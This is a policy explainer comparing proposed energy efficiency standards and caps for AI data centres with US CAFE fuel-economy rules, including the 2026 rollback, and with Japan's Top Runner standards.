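# Efficiency Standards and Caps for AI and Data-Centre Energy Use, Compared with Vehicle Fuel-Economy Rules

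## How computing energy can be limited, and why fuel economy is the comparison

Efficiency standards and caps for data centres are legal limits on the electricity that computing uses. An efficiency standard limits energy per unit of output but lets total use grow. A cap limits a total, such as the megawatts a grid operator may connect or the tonnes a power station may emit. Governments have begun to write both kinds of rule as artificial intelligence (AI) drives up demand for computing. People who argue about these rules often compare them with Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE), which grew out of a US act of 1975 and sets a minimum average miles per gallon for each carmaker's new vehicles. Whether CAFE is a good model depends on where a data centre's electricity goes.

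### What data centres use

US law has defined a data centre since 2007 as a facility that "primarily contains electronic equipment used to process, store, and transmit digital information". The definition, which appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), covers a room in an office block as well as a free-standing building. According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* (April 2025), servers use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre, storage about 5% and network equipment up to 5%. Cooling uses about 7% in an efficient "hyperscale" site, the kind that the largest technology companies run, and over 30% in the less efficient centres that ordinary firms operate for themselves.

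AI servers draw much more power than typical servers. Training a model and running it to answer requests (inference) both consist largely of multiplications, which specialised chips perform in parallel, and those chips draw a great deal of power. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (Omaar and Pasricha, 2026) cites measurements of about 1 kilowatt for a typical server and about 10 kilowatts for an AI server. Data centres have grown as well. Traditional ones draw 10 to 25 megawatts, according to the IEA, while the largest AI sites can exceed 100 megawatts, roughly the demand of 80,000 American households.

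Data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, and the IEA projected 945 TWh for 2030. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) puts consumption at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030, about 3% of world demand. Although the largest technology companies spent over $400 billion in the year between the two projections and planned to spend 75% more, the 2030 figure barely changed, because shortages of grid connections, turbines and memory chips limit how fast anyone can build. Consumption at AI-focused sites rose by 50% in 2025, against 17% for all data centres.

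The United States accounted for 45% of the world's data-centre electricity use in 2024, China for 25% and Europe for 15%, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*. (The IEA's "Europe" includes countries outside the European Union.) The IEA expects European consumption to rise by about 70% by 2030 and US consumption by 130%, to 425 TWh. That would keep the US share at about 45% and cut Europe's to 11 or 12%. Data centres would account for almost half of the growth in US electricity demand by 2030, according to Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption*. They used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and in January 2026 the Congressional Research Service cited projections of up to 12% by 2028.

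All of these numbers are estimates, and the American ones are based on limited reporting. When the US Energy Information Administration piloted a survey of 50 data centres, nine replied.

### The energy identity

A data centre's consumption is the product of three quantities:

**total energy = computing work × IT energy per unit of work × PUE**

Computing work is output such as payments processed, searches answered or, for a language model, tokens read and written. A token is about three quarters of an English word. IT energy per unit of work is the electricity that servers, storage and network equipment use to produce one unit of that output. Engineers often use the reciprocal. ASHRAE's *Energy and thermal efficiency*, from the professional society for heating and cooling engineers, defines energy efficiency as useful computational work per unit of energy.

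Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. If a building draws 12 megawatts and the computing equipment receives 10 of them, the PUE is 1.2. A small server room that uses as much energy for cooling and power supply as for computing has a PUE of 2. The minimum is 1.0, at which no energy goes to cooling, lighting or losses. On the IEA's figures for cooling, PUE is at least about 1.08 where cooling takes 7% of a site's electricity and at least about 1.43 where it takes 30%, before counting any other overhead.

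Suppose a data centre answers a billion requests a year, its equipment uses 1 watt-hour on each, and its PUE is 1.2. It consumes 1.2 gigawatt-hours a year. If better chips and software halve the energy per request while the number of requests triples, the total becomes 3 billion × 0.5 watt-hours × 1.2, or 1.8 gigawatt-hours. Consumption has risen by half even though efficiency has doubled. Lowering the PUE to 1.0, the lowest possible value, would still leave consumption at 1.5 gigawatt-hours, a quarter more than at the start.

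Total energy falls only if energy per unit of work, including the overhead measured by PUE, shrinks faster than the amount of work grows. In the early 2010s, according to the IEA, efficiency gains offset most of the growth in the use of computing equipment. More recently, the IEA reports that energy per AI task has fallen by at least a factor of ten a year, a faster improvement than any other in the history of energy, but the electricity use of AI-focused sites still rose by 50% in 2025. Taken at face value, with PUE constant, a tenfold fall and a 50% rise imply fifteen times as much work. This estimate is rough because some of the electricity goes to training and the tenfold figure compares similar tasks. But the major model providers reported only three times as many active users, so much of the growth must come from what each user asks for. Video generation, long chains of reasoning and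 "agentic" tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself, can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a short text answer.

Greater efficiency also makes a service cheaper, so people use more of it and part of the expected saving disappears. Economists call the lost part the rebound effect. Even without a rebound, the saving from efficiency is modest in the IEA's projections. Its High Efficiency Case assumes the same demand for digital services as the central projection, but faster improvements in software, hardware and buildings. This saves a little over 15%, and data centres still use about 970 TWh in 2035, twice the figure for 2025.

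### Standards, caps and prices

Governments have three main instruments for limiting this consumption, and each works on a different part of the identity.

| Instrument | What the law fixes | Term it acts on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency standard | Energy per unit of output | IT energy per unit of work, or PUE | Computing work, and so the total |
| Cap | A total, in megawatts, megawatt-hours or tonnes | The product of all three terms | How much work the operator fits under the limit |
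| Price | The cost of electricity or of a grid connection | None directly, all three through cost | The total |

Under a cap that fixes total energy use, halving the energy per unit of work lets the operator do twice the work but saves no electricity. A cap in megawatts limits quite tightly what the grid must be able to deliver at any moment, but its limit on annual energy is often loose. A limit of 100 megawatts allows at most 0.88 TWh a year, which a site would reach only by running at full power for all 8,760 hours. At the 55% average load that the IEA assumes in one of its calculations, the same site would use 0.48 TWh.

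A price lets the operator choose whether to buy better chips, improve the cooling, do less work or simply pay. Congress has shown more support for this approach than for the other two. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make AI data centres pay for the grid upgrades they require (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). The bill may make operators more careful with electricity, but it does not require them to be.

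Some analysts reject caps outright. Omaar and Pasricha, who write for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, hold that "electricity use on its own is not a policy problem" unless it raises household bills, weakens the grid or harms the environment. They point out that data centres will account for less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030, and they want the government to develop measures of energy per unit of work, which would help distinguish waste from higher output. They are right that total electricity use doesn't show how much work was done with it. But energy per unit of work doesn't show whether a particular grid can carry the load, and two of the harms they list, higher bills and a weaker grid, depend on how much power data centres draw in one place. Although data centres will account for under a tenth of demand growth worldwide, they will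 account for almost half of it in the United States.

### The comparison with fuel economy

Similarly, the fuel a car burns equals the miles driven times the gallons used per mile, and CAFE regulates only the gallons per mile. Carmakers must sell vehicles that burn less fuel per mile, but drivers can still go as far as they like. An efficiency standard for computing would likewise regulate a ratio and put the duty on the producer.

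American law already sets a binding efficiency standard for one piece of data-centre equipment, the computer-room air conditioner. The Department of Energy has regulated these units since 2012, and manufacturers must meet the standard when they ship them. The department's authority comes from the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, the same 1975 act that produced CAFE. AIwire's *An Efficiency Standard on Every Computer (and Server)* (2013) reported that the department had "determined tentatively" that the act also covered computers and servers. Thirteen years later, servers still have only a voluntary label, Energy Star, according to the Congressional Research Service's account of the federal rules.

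People who draw the comparison mostly use it to argue for better measurement. *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for AI companies to disclose their energy use and expects this to spur developers just as fuel-economy standards spurred carmakers. The parallel is loose, since CAFE sets a minimum and disclosure doesn't; the sticker on a new car's window would be a closer match. Two other papers use cars to explain why PUE is not enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts* compares a good PUE to knowing that the fuel reaches the engine without knowing the miles per gallon. NVIDIA's *Dial It In* likens PUE to measuring an engine's fuel without noticing how far the car has gone. NVIDIA sells chips, so it has a commercial interest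 in a measure that reflects their contribution, but it is right about PUE's limits, because PUE leaves out the middle term of the identity, the one closest to miles per gallon.

The comparison with fuel economy is weaker for a binding limit on energy per unit of AI work, because AI work has no unit as fixed as the mile. Published estimates of the energy used by one request to a language model range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours depending on the method, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026). Energy use varies even more between types of request. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, plots simple text generation on a scale that ends at 0.4 watt-hours and agentic tasks on one that ends at 60.

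It is also less clear who the producer is. A carmaker designs the whole vehicle and is responsible for its fuel economy. In a "colocation" data centre, where tenants rent space and bring their own servers, the landlord controls the cooling and so most of the PUE, while the energy per unit of work depends on the chipmaker, the tenant and whoever wrote the model. Only a company that runs its own models on sites it built comes close to the carmaker's position. But while a carmaker does not decide how far its customers drive, an AI company decides how many models to train and can release agents that generate thousands of requests nobody typed, so it also controls much of the first term, the amount of work done.

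### The legal position in the United States

In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no legally binding federal energy standards that apply explicitly to the operation of private data centres. The Department of Energy publishes guidance for the government's own facilities. Energy Star, a voluntary programme, has certified nearly 300 data centres, but it rates only the building and excludes the energy used by the computing equipment inside.

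In late October 2026 the United States still had no single enacted federal regime for data centres, and proposals were moving at different speeds, according to Jones (2026) in *Data Center Legislation Targets Footprint*. Three weeks earlier, Harder (2026), in *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime*, had described lawmakers as considering new costs and restrictions. In mid-November Piotrowski (2026), in *The U.S. needs a clean energy standard for AI data centers*, was still calling for a different kind of standard. Some of the bills would only prepare for later rules. One would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write methods for measuring data centres' energy and water use, according to the South Asian Herald's *Lawmakers push standards for data center energy use*. The European Union is further along. In September, Holt (2026) reported in *The EU will force data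 centers to disclose their energy and water* that it had proposed a labelling system as a step towards minimum performance standards.

A country with no standard can still choose which term of the identity to regulate, and it can learn from fifty years of limits on cars, power stations and computers. Three questions apply to each limit: what the regulator measured, how and on whose evidence it chose the number, and what happened to total energy use, which an efficiency standard does not cap and which, for computing, power stations have to supply.

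## United States fuel-economy standards for cars, 1975 to 2026

Congress created the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 to save petroleum, after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 and 1974 had pushed up its price. The act itself set the first standards for cars, which required a carmaker's new passenger cars to average 18 miles per gallon (mpg) in model year 1978 and 27.5 mpg in 1985, about double the average for new cars in 1974. Congress left the Department of Transportation to set standards for light trucks, a category that came to include minivans and most sport utility vehicles as well as pickups. The department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets those standards, and it now sets the standards for cars too.

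### How NHTSA chooses the number

As NHTSA (2025) explained in an interpretive rule that June, it must set separate standards for cars and light trucks for each model year, at the "maximum feasible average fuel economy level". It has to weigh four factors:

- Technological feasibility: whether carmakers can have the necessary technology ready for that model year.
- Economic practicability: whether the industry can afford the standard without heavy job losses or a serious loss of choice for buyers.
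- The effect of other federal vehicle standards on fuel economy. Safety equipment, for instance, adds weight.
- The need of the United States to conserve energy, which takes in fuel prices, the balance of payments, the environment and foreign policy.

The act gives these factors no weights. NHTSA's staff compare several possible standards by running them through a computer model of the car market. The model adds fuel-saving technology to each company's vehicles until the company complies or runs out of worthwhile options. It then estimates prices, sales, the scrapping of old cars, miles driven, crashes and fuel burned. In its December 2025 proposal to weaken the standards, NHTSA (2025) compared three alternatives for each group of model years and chose the second.

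Congress also barred NHTSA from considering electric cars or the trading of compliance credits when it decides what is feasible, although carmakers may use both to comply. The main legal argument for the later rollback rested on an interpretation of this ban.

Such wide discretion has let the standards rise and fall with elections. The car standard did stay at 27.5 mpg from 1990 to 2010, partly because Congress barred NHTSA from raising it for several of those years. A 2012 rule then aimed for an average of 48.7 to 49.7 mpg by 2025, before credits, according to DieselNet's *USA*, a guide to vehicle regulation. In 2020 the first Trump administration cut the yearly increase from about 5% to 1.5%. The Biden administration raised it to 8% for model years 2024 and 2025 and 10% for 2026, according to the IEA's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Standards for Model Years 2024-2026*. In 2024 it added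 standards projected to reach 50.4 mpg in model year 2031. In 2026 NHTSA applied the same four factors and arrived at 34.9 mpg for that model year.

### From the test bench to the fleet average

In the tests, a car runs indoors on rollers through two fixed speed patterns, one for the city and one for the highway, and neither goes above 60 miles per hour. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) weights the city result at 55% and the highway result at 45%. For passenger cars, the law requires the agency to use its 1975 procedure or one that gives comparable results. The air conditioning stays off, so a more efficient air conditioner did not improve a car's result until the EPA began to grant adjustments for it.

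NHTSA then combines the results for all the vehicles in a company's fleet:

**fleet average = number of vehicles ÷ sum of (1 ÷ mpg of each vehicle)**

A fleet with equal numbers of 20 mpg and 40 mpg cars averages 2 ÷ (1/20 + 1/40), or 26.7 mpg. The ordinary average of 30 mpg would be too high because the less efficient cars burn more fuel over the same distance. If one car of each kind drives 1,200 miles, the first burns 60 gallons and the second burns 30, so together they travel 2,400 miles on 90 gallons, or 26.7 mpg.

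The formula also limits how much a few very efficient vehicles can raise the fleet average. If nine of every ten vehicles a company sells get 30 mpg and the tenth is electric and counts as burning no fuel, the fleet average is 10 ÷ (9/30), or 33.3 mpg. That is only a ninth higher than if all ten got 30 mpg.

Through model year 2010, every company's cars had to meet the same standard of 27.5 mpg. Companies that made small cars met it easily, but those that made large cars had a reason to shrink them. According to NHTSA's 2025 proposal, the strict early standards led carmakers to cut size and weight, which raised the risk of injury and death for people in the smaller vehicles. In 2007 Congress required an attribute-based standard, one that varies with a feature of the product. Japan used weight, while NHTSA uses a vehicle's footprint, which is the distance between its axles multiplied by the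 distance between its left and right wheels. Each vehicle's target, in gallons per mile, rises linearly with footprint, except among the smallest and largest vehicles, where it stays constant.

NHTSA applies the fleet formula to these targets to calculate the average each company must achieve. If a company sells equal numbers of a small car with a 50 mpg target and a large one with a 40 mpg target, it must average 44.4 mpg. If it sells three large cars for every small one, the requirement drops to 42.1 mpg. Figures such as 50.4 and 34.9 mpg are therefore forecasts of the average requirement, based on the vehicles NHTSA expects people to buy, and are not themselves requirements for any individual company.

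### Credits and fines

A company earns one credit per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon by which its fleet beats its requirement. It can use the credits to cover a shortfall up to three years earlier or five years later, and the 2007 act let it sell them to other companies.

A company that still fell short after using its credits paid a fine for each tenth of a mile per gallon of shortfall, multiplied by the number of vehicles in the fleet. The rate started at $5 and had reached $17 by model year 2024. At the $17 rate, a company that sold 200,000 cars averaging 26.7 mpg against a requirement of 28.7 would owe 20 × $17 × 200,000, or $68 million, which is $340 a car. General Motors paid $128 million for its 2016 and 2017 models, and Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Chrysler, paid $235 million for 2018 and 2019.

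The fine also capped the price of credits, since no company would pay more for a credit than the fine it avoided. In practice, CAFE worked partly as a price on missing the standard, because a carmaker could improve its vehicles, buy credits from one that had, or pay the fine.

### How much fuel the standards saved

New light vehicles now go almost twice as far on a gallon as they did in 1975. In *Two trillion gallons*, Greene, Sims and Muratori (2020) estimated how much fuel this saved. They adjusted each model year's laboratory fuel economy for real driving conditions, then weighted it by the number of vehicles of each age on the road and how much people drove them. The result closely matched the Federal Highway Administration's estimates, which are based on traffic counts and fuel-tax records.

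They then compared the fuel Americans burned from 1975 to 2018 with what Americans would have burned if vehicles had been no more efficient than in 1975. The estimate allows for people driving somewhat less because each mile would cost more, and for higher American demand raising the world price of oil. The fuel saved comes to about 2 trillion gallons, more than the country's light vehicles had used in the previous 15 years, according to Gabbatiss (2020), in *Fuel savings in US cars have ‘cut 17bn tonnes of CO2’*.

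Some of this saving would have happened without any standard, because expensive gasoline leads people to buy more efficient cars. Greene and his co-authors therefore modelled a second scenario in which fuel economy responded only to the price of gasoline, using a rough rule from earlier research that a 10% rise in price improves fuel economy by 2 to 3%. Prices accounted for about a fifth of the saving. They attributed the rest, about 1.6 trillion gallons, to CAFE and the EPA's greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles.

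The figure of 2 trillion gallons is better supported than the four-fifths share. Thomas Klier, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, told Gabbatiss that even the researchers regard the split as "educated guesses". The method also credits the standards with everything that prices do not explain, including any improvement that engineers would have made anyway. The years when the car standard did not change support Greene's view. Engines kept improving, yet the average fuel economy of new vehicles fell from 22.0 mpg in 1987 to 19.3 in 2004, by the EPA's estimate of real driving. But gasoline was cheap for most of those years, so the decline does not show how much each cause mattered.

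Total fuel use did not fall, because travel by light vehicles rose by 134% between 1975 and 2018. Even if every vehicle on the road had doubled its miles per gallon, that much travel would have used 17% more fuel than in 1975. The fleet's average fuel economy less than doubled because many people drove older cars.

### The rebound effect

Some of the extra travel was a rebound from better fuel economy. The size of a rebound depends on *s*, the share of energy in the total cost of a service, and on the price elasticity *η*, the percentage by which demand grows when the price of the service falls by 1%.

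Suppose efficiency improves enough to cut the energy used per mile by a small percentage *g*.

1. The energy cost of a mile also falls by *g*.
2. Energy is only a share *s* of the cost of driving, so the total cost of a mile falls by *s* × *g*.
3. Demand rises by *η* × *s* × *g*.
4. Total energy is miles multiplied by energy per mile, so it changes by *ηsg* − *g*.

This gives the rebound formula:

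**fall in total energy ≈ (1 − ηs) × efficiency gain**

The product *ηs* is the share of the expected saving that rebound cancels. If fuel is a quarter of the cost of driving and *η* is 0.4, a 10% cut in fuel per mile lowers the cost of a mile by 2.5%. People then drive 1% more, so total fuel use falls by about 9% instead of 10%. Greater efficiency raises total energy use only if *ηs* is greater than 1, which in this example requires *η* to be above 4. The formula holds for small changes at a constant energy price and leaves out growth in demand from other causes, such as rising incomes.

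Small and Van Dender (2007), in *Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel*, estimated *ηs* directly by measuring how miles driven in US states changed with the fuel cost per mile from 1966 to 2001, controlling for incomes, urbanisation and the strictness of CAFE. Rebound cancelled an average of 4.5% of the expected fuel saving in the short run and 22.2% in the long run. At the incomes and fuel costs of 1997 to 2001, the figures fell to 2.2% and 10.7%.

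Greene gave Gabbatiss two reasons for such a decline. As people grow richer, their time matters more to them than the cost of fuel, and as cars become more efficient, fuel makes up a smaller share of the cost of a mile. The second reason corresponds to a fall in *s* in the formula.

Other studies have produced both higher and lower estimates. Frondel, Peters and Vance (2008), in *Identifying the Rebound*, followed German households and put the loss at 57 to 67%. West, Hoekstra and colleagues (2017), in *Vehicle Miles (Not) Traveled*, found no rebound in Texas. They studied the 2009 "Cash for Clunkers" programme, which paid people to trade in cars rated at 18 mpg or less, and compared owners whose cars just qualified with owners whose cars just missed qualifying. The eligible owners bought more efficient cars but drove no more than the others, probably because the new cars were also smaller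 and less powerful.

Small and Van Dender's long-run figures imply that halving fuel cost per mile raises travel by 8 to 17% across the American fleet. Without this effect, travel would still have roughly doubled after 1975. Most of the 134% increase in travel came from growth in population, incomes and the number of drivers.

The choice of rebound estimate still affects where NHTSA sets the standard. NHTSA assumed a rebound of 20% in 2020, when it weakened CAFE, and 10% in 2022 and 2024, when it tightened the rule. A higher figure makes a strict standard look worse because it implies that the standard saves less fuel and that the extra driving causes more crashes.

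### The case against the standards

Many economists would replace CAFE with a higher fuel tax. A tax affects every driver immediately, whereas a standard affects only new vehicles, and the fleet takes well over a decade to turn over. A tax also discourages driving, while a standard encourages it by reducing the fuel cost per mile. Austin and Dinan (2005), in *Clearing the Air*, modelled a rise of 3.8 mpg in the standards and found that a tax would save the same amount of gasoline over 14 years at 58 to 71% lower cost. Karplus and colleagues (2013), in *Should a Vehicle Fuel Economy Standard Be Combined with an Economy-Wide Greenhouse Gas Emissions Constraint?*, found a much larger gap using a model of the whole economy, in which a standard cost at least six to fourteen times as much as a tax for the same cut in gasoline use.

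Defenders of CAFE reply that the realistic alternative to a standard may be no policy at all, because Congress has not raised the federal gasoline tax, 18.4 cents a gallon, since 1993. They also argue that buyers may undervalue future fuel savings, in which case even a well-designed tax would lead them to buy too little efficiency. *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases* (Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem, 2021) examined how far prices fell after Hyundai and Kia admitted in 2012 that they had overstated the fuel economy of many of their cars. It found that buyers demanded only 16 to 39 cents off the price for each extra dollar of expected fuel cost. But *Are Consumers Myopic?* (Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer, 2013) had found that car prices reflected fuel costs almost fully. If that finding is right, the economic case for a standard over a tax is much weaker.

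A different complaint is that carmakers put most of their technical progress into making vehicles heavier and more powerful. *Automobiles on Steroids* (Knittel, 2011) estimated the trade-offs between fuel economy, weight and power, and how engineering improved them each year. Between 1980 and 2006, the fuel economy of new vehicles rose by about 15%, while weight rose by 26% and horsepower by 107%. If weight and power had stayed at their 1980 levels, fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60%. This is stronger evidence against leaving a standard unchanged than against standards in general. Knittel also found that carmakers could meet the targets of the 2007 act largely by halting the growth in weight and power.

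Carmakers could comply more easily by selling vehicles that counted as trucks rather than cars. From 1996 to 2004 light trucks had to average only 20.7 mpg, a quarter less than cars. NHTSA blames the separate standards for the near-disappearance of station wagons, which counted as cars, in favour of minivans and crossovers, which counted as trucks. Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small hatchback with removable rear seats and a flat load floor, qualified as a truck and so raised the company's truck average. Light trucks grew from about a fifth of new vehicles in 1975 to over 60% in 2023, though cheap gasoline and changing tastes also contributed.

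Footprint targets made shrinking cars less attractive, but they gave carmakers a reason to enlarge them. Whitefoot and Skerlos (2012), in *Design Incentives to Increase Vehicle Size*, simulated how companies would respond and found that average vehicle size could grow by 2 to 32%, lowering fuel economy by 1 to 4 mpg. The size range is wide because little was known about how much buyers would pay for larger vehicles.

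Critics also doubt the laboratory figures. The tests overstate what drivers get on the road, and NHTSA now says the EPA's adjustments rewarded technologies "with uncertain real-world benefits", such as systems that stop the engine at red lights. Hyundai and Kia paid a $100 million penalty in 2014 for overstating their figures. Greene's adjusted figures closely match the fuel-tax records, which is a good answer to these doubts for the fleet as a whole up to 2018, but the match does not show that each technology saved as much fuel as the EPA's adjustment assumed.

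### The rollback of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Congress used a budget act to cut the fine for missing a CAFE standard to zero, as Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026) recounts. NHTSA still had to set standards, but companies no longer owed anything for missing them. The fine had also capped the price of credits, and the law firm Gibson Dunn judged in *NHTSA Proposes Overhaul of Fuel Economy Standards* that cutting it to zero effectively eliminated their value.

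The EPA's greenhouse-gas standards ran alongside CAFE and were backed by the Clean Air Act's stronger penalties, so they could have kept up the pressure on carmakers, but the agency repealed them all in February 2026. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) concludes that the act does not authorise vehicle standards in response to global climate change.

NHTSA's administrator signed the new CAFE standards, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (NHTSA, 2026), on 25 September 2026. They cover model years 2022 to 2031 and took effect on 30 November. Carmakers had already sold or begun building the earlier models, so the standards have a practical effect only from model year 2028. *It's Official* (2026), on the enthusiasts' site AutoSpies, gives separate figures for cars and trucks.

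| | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Projected average requirement, 2031 | 50.4 mpg | 34.9 mpg |
| Passenger cars, 2031 | 65.8 mpg | 40.2 mpg |
| Light trucks, 2031 | 45.4 mpg | 26.4 mpg |
| Fine per vehicle for each 0.1 mpg of shortfall | $17 | $0 |
| Sale of new credits to other companies | Allowed | Banned from model year 2028 |

AutoSpies puts the old average at 49.3 mpg rather than 50.4, probably because NHTSA recalculated it with newer sales forecasts. Putting 49.3 into the fleet formula shows that the two rules also classify vehicles differently. The old car and truck targets average 49.3 mpg only if about a quarter of new vehicles count as cars, while the new targets average 34.9 mpg only if about 71% do. This fits NHTSA's plan to reclassify vehicles from model year 2028, which would move many crossovers into the car category and narrow the loophole the agency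 blames for the loss of the station wagon. The change also makes the separate car and truck figures hard to compare between the rules, because part of the drop in each comes from moving crossovers, which are less efficient than most cars but more efficient than most trucks.

The government's legal case rests on the ban on considering electric cars. NHTSA says that its earlier rules included existing electric vehicles in the baseline from which it calculated increases, and that their very high ratings raised the requirement for all carmakers. The baseline for the new standards is gasoline and diesel vehicles, including hybrids that do not plug in. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the change ended an "illegal mandate" to build electric cars. *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over eased vehicle fuel economy rules* (St. John, 2026) reports that no such mandate ever existed.

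The fleet formula shows why they disagree. A company whose gasoline vehicles average 34.9 mpg needs 31% electric sales to average 50.4 mpg, if electric vehicles count as using no fuel. It could sell fewer electric vehicles by selling more hybrids or buying credits. The old standard did not require carmakers to make electric cars, but a large carmaker would have struggled to meet it without them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most of the industry, told Roll Call that the old rules "effectively required a switchover to electric vehicles" and welcomed the new one.

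According to the US Department of Transportation's *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize “Freedom Means Affordable Cars” Initiative*, the rule will cut the average price of a new vehicle by $1,300, save Americans $138 billion over five years, and prevent 1,900 deaths. The department expects fewer deaths because lower prices should lead people to replace older, less safe cars sooner.

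NHTSA's own analysis undercuts much of this. The agency projects that the average vehicle will cost about $1,289 less to build and over $1,600 more to fuel during its life. The buyer pays for the extra fuel either way but gets the $1,289 only if the carmaker passes it on, and experts told St. John that looser standards do not necessarily make cars cheaper. If prices don't fall, the projected saving of lives is also doubtful. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, pointed out that the extra fuel would cost even more at current fuel prices, which the conflict over the Strait of Hormuz has driven up.

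NHTSA expects Americans to burn 121 billion more gallons of fuel by 2050 than they would have under the old standards, an increase of 4.6%. The extra fuel equals about 6% of what Greene and his co-authors estimated the country had saved by 2018. The new requirement allows 44% more fuel per mile than the old one, but total consumption should rise far less, partly because new vehicles replace old ones slowly and partly because many people will buy efficient cars anyway.

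It is unclear whether the new standard requires any improvement. Roll Call describes 34.9 mpg as a modest rise from an average of about 30.1 in 2024, but the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued Over Fuel Economy Rollback* (2026) states that the rule allows the 2031 fleet to be less efficient than the 2024 one. The two accounts probably differ because 30.1 is an estimate of fuel economy on the road, while 34.9 is a laboratory figure, which would be several miles per gallon lower on the road. If so, the Center is probably right.

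Credit trading continues for a few more years. Companies can still use credits earned through model year 2027, but they cannot sell credits earned from 2028 on. NHTSA had argued that trading gave makers of electric cars a windfall, paid for by companies that could have spent the money on improving their gasoline models. This fairly describes where the money went, but the payments also rewarded companies that beat the standard and let the others comply more cheaply, which was the purpose of the system. Because companies have no fine to avoid, they have little reason to buy credits even while trading is allowed.

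On 2 October, within a week of the announcement, the Sierra Club, the Center for Biological Diversity, the Environmental Defense Fund and two other groups asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. A coalition of 26 states, counties and cities sued the same day, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison files lawsuit challenging Trump Administration’s illegal rollback*, 2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation has backed the government in court.

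Challengers are likely to argue in court that 34.9 mpg is not the maximum feasible level. *Comments of the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy* (2026), by the research and advocacy group of that name, made that objection to the proposed rule and also criticised NHTSA for leaving plug-in vehicles out of the baseline. A court that agreed could strike down the new standards and bring back the old ones. Only Congress can bring back the fine, so carmakers could miss the restored standards without paying anything.

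## Japan's Top Runner standards, from cars to data centres

Japan has regulated cars, computers, servers and data centres under a single energy conservation law, which dates from 1979. For cars and other manufactured goods, the government uses a method called Top Runner, which bases the standard for every manufacturer on the performance of the most efficient product on the market. For data centres, it uses a looser version, with a benchmark taken from the best-performing operators. Japan is therefore the closest case of a fuel-economy method being applied to computing.

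### How the best product becomes the standard

Top Runner covers 32 kinds of product, according to *Measures for the Data-Centre Business* (2026), by Japan's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy. The agency is part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, describe how the method works for cars:

1. The government divides cars into classes by weight.
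2. In each class it finds the car with the best fuel economy on sale, leaving out cars with alternative power trains.
3. It sets the target for the class a certain percentage above that car's fuel economy, to allow for technical progress.
4. In a target year several years later, the average fuel economy of each company's sales must reach the average of the targets for the cars it sold.

Suppose the best light car on sale burns 5 litres per 100 kilometres and the best heavy car burns 8. If the government expects improvements of 4% and 5%, the targets are 4.8 and 7.6 litres. A company that sells 60,000 light cars and 40,000 heavy ones must average no more than 0.6 × 4.8 + 0.4 × 7.6, or 5.92 litres. If its light cars average 5.0 litres and its heavy cars 7.2, its fleet averages 5.88 litres. The company complies because its heavy cars beat their target by enough to offset the light cars, which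 miss theirs.

This resembles CAFE, except that companies have to comply only in the target year and cannot buy credits from each other. A bigger difference is that NHTSA bases its standards on a forecast of what the industry can manage, whereas the Japanese government can point to a car already on sale, which makes it hard for manufacturers to argue that the target is impossible. Officials still have to decide how to divide cars into classes, how much progress to expect and which technologies to exclude when they identify the most efficient car. Excluding alternative power trains lowers the target, much as leaving plug-in cars out of the baseline did for NHTSA in 2026.

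### Bunching at the weight steps

Japan's targets for cars are attribute-based, like the American footprint targets, but they depend on weight and fall in steps as weight rises. Under the standard for 2010, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car just below 1,520 kilograms and 10.5 for a car at 1,520 kilograms, so a manufacturer could cut the lighter car's target by almost a fifth by adding a few kilograms.

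Ito and Sallee (2018) tested whether manufacturers did this. They used government records of all new models on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013 and applied bunching analysis, which economists developed to study how taxpayers respond to tax thresholds. They counted the models in each 10-kilogram weight band and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands at the steps. The curve estimates how many models each band would hold if the steps offered no advantage. Any excess at a step represents models that manufacturers made heavier to reach it. Ito and Sallee assumed that these models came from the class just below, and adjusted the curve so that the total number of models stayed the same. Some cars may have moved up two classes, so their estimate of the added weight is cautious.

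The 1,520-kilogram step had 3.75 times as many models as the curve predicted, and the 2,020-kilogram step had 8.5 times as many. Overall, the rule made about 10% of models heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms, or roughly a tenth of their weight.

This pattern is hard to explain any other way, because when the government introduced a new standard with narrower classes in 2009, models began to cluster at the new steps. The very small "kei" cars, whose targets hardly varied with weight, also support this explanation. Most became slightly lighter when manufacturers redesigned them to meet the new standard.

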